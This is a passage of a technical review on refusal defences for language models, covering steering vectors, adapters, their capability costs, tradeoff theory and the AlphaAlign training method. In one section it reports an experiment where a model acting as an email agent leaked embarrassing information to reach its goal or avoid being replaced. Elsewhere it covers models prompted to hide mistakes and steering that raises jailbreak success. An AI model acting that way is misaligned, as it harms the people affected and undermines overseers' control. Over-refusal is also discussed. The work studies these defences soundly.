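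| Defence | MMLU | GSM8K | Coding | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (score) | 73.8 | 96.2 | 45.8 | 78.3 |
| Safety prompt | +0.1 | +0.1 | −1.4 | −1.4 |
| Constitution prompt | −1.7 | 0.0 | −0.9 | −6.7 |
| Refusal steering | −0.5 | −0.1 | −1.9 | −0.9 |
| LoRA adapter | −4.2 | −2.2 | −20.8 | −14.3 |
| ReLU adapter | −2.9 | −4.6 | −7.7 | −13.1 |

Refusal steering lowered scores by less than 2 points on every test. The trained adapters caused the large losses, and the LoRA adapter reduced the model's coding ability by almost half.

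Much of this damage seems to come from training on prose, whatever its moral content. The ReLU steers trained only on the documents about careful work lost 33 points on tool use. Subtracting them from the constitutional steers reduced the tool-use loss from 28.6 points to 13.1. For LoRA, subtraction reduced the loss only from 17.5 points to 14.3.

MMLU alone would have shown a drop of about 4 points at most, partly because of how researchers often score it. Lowet and Kurzeja compared the model's probabilities for the four answer letters and took the highest as its answer. The model doesn't write anything, so it can't lose points by refusing. Suppose the right letter has a logit of 5, the best wrong letter 3 and "Sorry" 1. If a defence raises "Sorry" to 8, the model would refuse the question in real use, but the right letter still has the highest logit of the four, so the answer counts as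 correct.

Length is another reason. An MMLU answer takes one token, while a program can take hundreds, and one bad token can break it. If a model has a 99.99% chance of choosing an acceptable token at each step, a 300-token program is correct about 97% of the time. If that chance drops to 99.9%, the program is correct only about 74% of the time, but a one-token answer is affected by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

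GSM8K requires models to write out their working, so it revealed CAST's failures. But it contains no programs or function calls, and most of the adapters' damage didn't show up in its scores. Defences such as ROSI, whose developers checked ability mainly with short-answer tests, may therefore harm ability in ways that nobody has measured.

### Why the cost grows faster than the benefit

Wu and colleagues found that stronger steering always made models worse at following instructions. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, offer a mathematical explanation. They score an aligned reply as +1 and a misaligned one as −1, and call the expected score $B$. If the model refuses 75% of harmful requests and answers the rest, $B$ is 0.5. With steering strength α,

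$$B(\alpha) \ge \tanh\big(k\alpha + \operatorname{artanh} B_0\big)$$

where $B_0$ is the score without steering. The constant $k$ reflects how clearly the vector separates aligned from misaligned answers and how strongly it affects the last layer. The curve rises almost in a straight line at first and flattens as it approaches 1.

Helpfulness follows a different curve. For a question unrelated to the behaviour, let $P_0$ be the probability of a correct answer without steering. With high probability,

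$$P(\alpha) \le \frac{P_0}{P_0 + (1-P_0)\,c\,\big(1 + \tfrac{1}{2}q^2\alpha^2\big)}$$

where $q$ measures how much the vector disturbs the logits and $c$ is a constant no greater than 1.

The square comes from gains and losses that cancel. On an unrelated question, the vector has no reason to favour wrong answers, so it raises the logits of some and lowers others at random. Take two equally likely wrong answers, and suppose steering adds $q\alpha$ to one logit and subtracts it from the other. Compared with the right answer, their combined weight changes by a factor of

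$$\frac{e^{q\alpha} + e^{-q\alpha}}{2} \approx 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}q^2\alpha^2$$

For small α this is barely above 1. The intended behaviour has no such cancellation, because the vector pushes consistently in one direction.

The next table shows the two bounds for invented values: $k = q = 0.5$, $c = 1$, a model that refuses 25% of harmful requests without steering, and a question it answers correctly 80% of the time.

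| α | Harmful requests refused, at least | Correct answers, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 80% |
| 1 | 48% | 78% |
| 2 | 71% | 73% |
| 4 | 95% | 57% |

Going from 0 to 1 raises refusal by about 23 points and lowers accuracy by 2 points. Going from 2 to 4 raises refusal by about the same amount but lowers accuracy by 16 points.

Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2 13B, a model from 2023. Its behaviour followed the predicted curve, and its performance on MMLU questions and a coding test peaked near zero steering and fell roughly as a parabola. Nguyen and colleagues' later MMLU results fit the theory only partly. When they raised the steering strength in two equal steps, one of their three Llama models lost more accuracy in the second step, but the other two lost more in the first.

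The bound on helpfulness is also loose. Wolf and colleagues found that $c$ was at most 0.5. With $c = 0.5$, the upper limit in the invented example would be 89% without any steering, well above the true 80%. The formula therefore guarantees a loss only once steering is fairly strong, and the evidence for a gentle decline at low strengths comes from the experiments.

The cancellation occurs only when the disturbance is random, which is a more serious limit for refusal. On a harmless request that resembles a harmful one, a refusal vector consistently makes "Sorry" more likely, so the harm starts to grow as soon as steering begins, just as the benefit does. Weak steering is a reasonable way to protect unrelated abilities, but the theory gives no similar reason to expect it to prevent over-refusal.

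### Effects on other behaviour

Refusal steering can also change behaviour other than refusal. Lowet and Kurzeja had Qwen3.5-4B act as an email agent at a fictional company, where it could leak embarrassing information to reach its goal or avoid being replaced. It leaked such information in 39% of its responses without a defence and in 8% with refusal steering. The safety prompt made no clear difference. In a separate audit, refusal steering lowered the model's score for reinforcing users' delusions from 8.6 to 2.8 on a scale of 1 to 10. Part of the improvement may come from the model declining more often, which gives it fewer chances to misbehave.

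Conversely, steering for something unrelated can change refusal. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, steered six models for traits such as openness, sycophancy and hallucination, then gave them harmful requests. On plain requests, the attack success rate usually changed by less than 15 points. With two simple kinds of jailbreak prompt, it rose by up to 57 points for some traits and fell by up to 50 for others.

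What the trait means was a poor guide to its effect, but its geometry was a good one. If $\hat r$ is the refusal direction with length 1, adding a vector $v$ with strength α moves an activation along $\hat r$ by

$$\alpha\, v\cdot\hat r = \alpha\,\lVert v\rVert\cos(v,\hat r)$$

A vector of length 10 with a cosine similarity of −0.3 moves the activation 3 units away from refusal at α = 1, whatever trait it represents. In five of the six models, this similarity explained at least 85% of the differences between traits in their effect on attack success. Li and colleagues found no relationship in the smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B.

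Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models were more sensitive to a vector's similarity to the refusal direction. On the 32B model, a similarity of 0.1 would lower attack success by about 19 points per unit of strength compared with a perpendicular vector, against about 13 points on the 7B model. The side effect extended to harmless requests, which models refused much more often when the vector pointed partly towards refusal and less often when it pointed away.

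The obvious repair is to subtract the overlap before steering:

$$v_\perp = v - (v\cdot\hat r)\,\hat r$$

If $v = (3, 4)$ and $\hat r = (1, 0)$, the repair leaves $(0, 4)$. It reduced the average change in attack success by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model. If the overlap with this one direction were the whole cause, the repair should have removed nearly all of the effect. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal depends on further directions, or that later layers rebuild the part that the repair removes. The similarity is therefore a useful warning sign, but an operator who steers a model for tone or personality still has to test its refusals afterwards.

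Steering can restore good behaviour other than refusal. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B system prompts telling them to hide their mistakes or to dismiss people in distress. They fitted a logistic regression to honest and dishonest replies from 50 scenarios and used its weights as the honesty direction $\hat v$. They did the same for compassion. Adding a fixed vector along this direction made the models largely honest or compassionate again, but on Llama it lowered scores on all three tests of general ability, including MMLU.

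A selective version did less damage. It measures each token's position $\rho = h\cdot\hat v$ and intervenes only below the classifier's boundary $m$:

$$h' = h + 2\alpha\,(m-\rho)\,\hat v \quad \text{if } \rho < m$$

At α = 1, this reflects the token across the boundary. If the boundary $m$ is 2, a token at 0.5 moves to 3.5 and a token at 1.9 moves to 2.1, while a token at 2.5 stays put. This version preserved ability best and caused less repetition in long conversations. A related version, which moves every token below the boundary to one fixed position, reduced Llama's ability when used to steer it towards honesty. Many tokens from ordinary prompts lay near or below the boundary, so the method steered them too. Conditional refusal steering fails in the same way when its detector misclassifies maths problems as harmful requests.

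The honesty direction also worked outside the situations used to compute it. On MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure, Llama's honesty score rose from 53.6% to 75.5% with the reflecting version and to 81.2% with the fixed-position version. Both versions restored honesty in a copy of the model that had become less honest after fine-tuning on risky financial data.

### What the model still contains

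None of these methods removes hazardous knowledge. A defence that acts on the prompt, the logits or the activations leaves the weights unchanged. ROSI changes the weights, but only by adding a push along the refusal direction. As Li and colleagues put it, alignment leaves unsafe capabilities "suppressed, not erased". This partly explains why scores on knowledge tests can stay so stable, since the chemistry that helps a model pass an exam overlaps with the chemistry that a dangerous answer would require.

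A defence lasts only as long as somebody keeps it in place. A company that serves a model through its own interface can ensure that every request passes through the defence, but anyone who holds the weights can run the model without it or reverse a permanent edit. For a model with public weights, training-free refusal therefore protects the users of a service that applies it but does little to stop a determined person with their own copy.

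Harm that the model doesn't recognise also goes unrefused, and a stronger vector can only make the model refuse more requests of every kind.

### Light training as an alternative

Training on labelled requests could in principle teach a model new distinctions, and it can take little data. *AlphaAlign* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning with a single label per request, harmful or harmless. It provides no examples of good reasoning or good refusals, and fewer than 200 training steps are enough.

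During training, a template tells the model to write down its reasoning about safety and then give an answer, much as a judging prompt does. The reward has three parts:

1. The model earns points for following this format.
2. If the request is harmful, it earns points for refusing. If the request is harmless, it loses the same number of points for refusing. A search for set refusal phrases decides whether an answer counts as a refusal.
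3. For a harmless request, a separate reward model scores several answers for helpfulness. Answers that score above the group's average earn extra points, and the others earn none.

If four answers score 2, 4, 6 and 8, for example, the average is 5 and the standard deviation is about 2.2, so the extra rewards are 0, 0, 0.45 and 1.34. A mediocre answer to a harmless request gets no extra reward but isn't punished, so the model doesn't learn to refuse as a way of avoiding a poor score.

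The table shows results for three aligned models. The harmless requests come from CoCoNot and resemble ones that a model should decline. The refusal rates on these requests are calculated from the published accuracy.

| Model | Jailbreak success on WildGuardTest | Harmless requests refused | MMLU, change in points | GSM8K, change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.6% → 6.4% | 11.1% → 8.7% | −0.1 | +4.4 |
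| Llama-3.2-3B | 14.0% → 2.4% | 11.1% → 8.7% | −2.1 | −8.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.1% → 0.3% | 3.7% → 6.9% | −1.6 | +2.9 |

On the two smaller models, AlphaAlign reduced both harmful answers and false refusals, which uniform steering rarely does. But it made the 7B model refuse more harmless requests, and it lowered Llama's maths score by 8.3 points. The best conditional steering gave similar results. AlphaSteer also stopped most attacks on Qwen2.5-7B, with little effect on false refusals or maths. The two teams used different attacks and different harmless requests, so their results don't show which method is better.

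Zhang and colleagues interpret their result as evidence that the model already had the necessary awareness and that training merely encouraged the model to use it. The small number of training steps and an experiment on the base version of Qwen2.5-3B both support this interpretation. In the experiment, the model began to recognise harmful requests early in training with the safety reward alone. But the labels could have taught the model something new, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

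AlphaAlign and AlphaSteer differ more clearly in practice. AlphaAlign needs permission to change the weights, a reward model and enough computing power to generate several answers to each training request. The trained model runs in ordinary software, but it writes out its safety reasoning before it answers. AlphaSteer is much quicker to fit, and an operator can switch it off for a single request, but it needs software that can change activations.

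### Larger and newer models

Most of the evidence on training-free refusal comes from open models with roughly 7 to 20 billion parameters, and some comes from smaller ones. Zhang and colleagues tested models with at most 7 billion parameters, and Lowet and Kurzeja tested models with up to 8 billion. The experiments by Arditi and colleagues and those on Jailbreak Antidote included models with up to 72 billion, but only models from 2024 or earlier.

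Herbster and colleagues provide the best evidence that steering still works on larger and more recent models. They tested one model with 70 billion parameters and another released in 2026, but they steered for honesty and compassion and left refusal for future work. The results of Li and colleagues suggest that refusal in larger models responds more strongly to a push along the refusal direction. A lower steering strength could therefore be enough, but mistakes in direction or strength would also do more harm.

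Outside researchers can test only prompts on the largest commercial models, as in the experiment with GPT-5.2, so only the developers can find out whether conditional steering would do better there.
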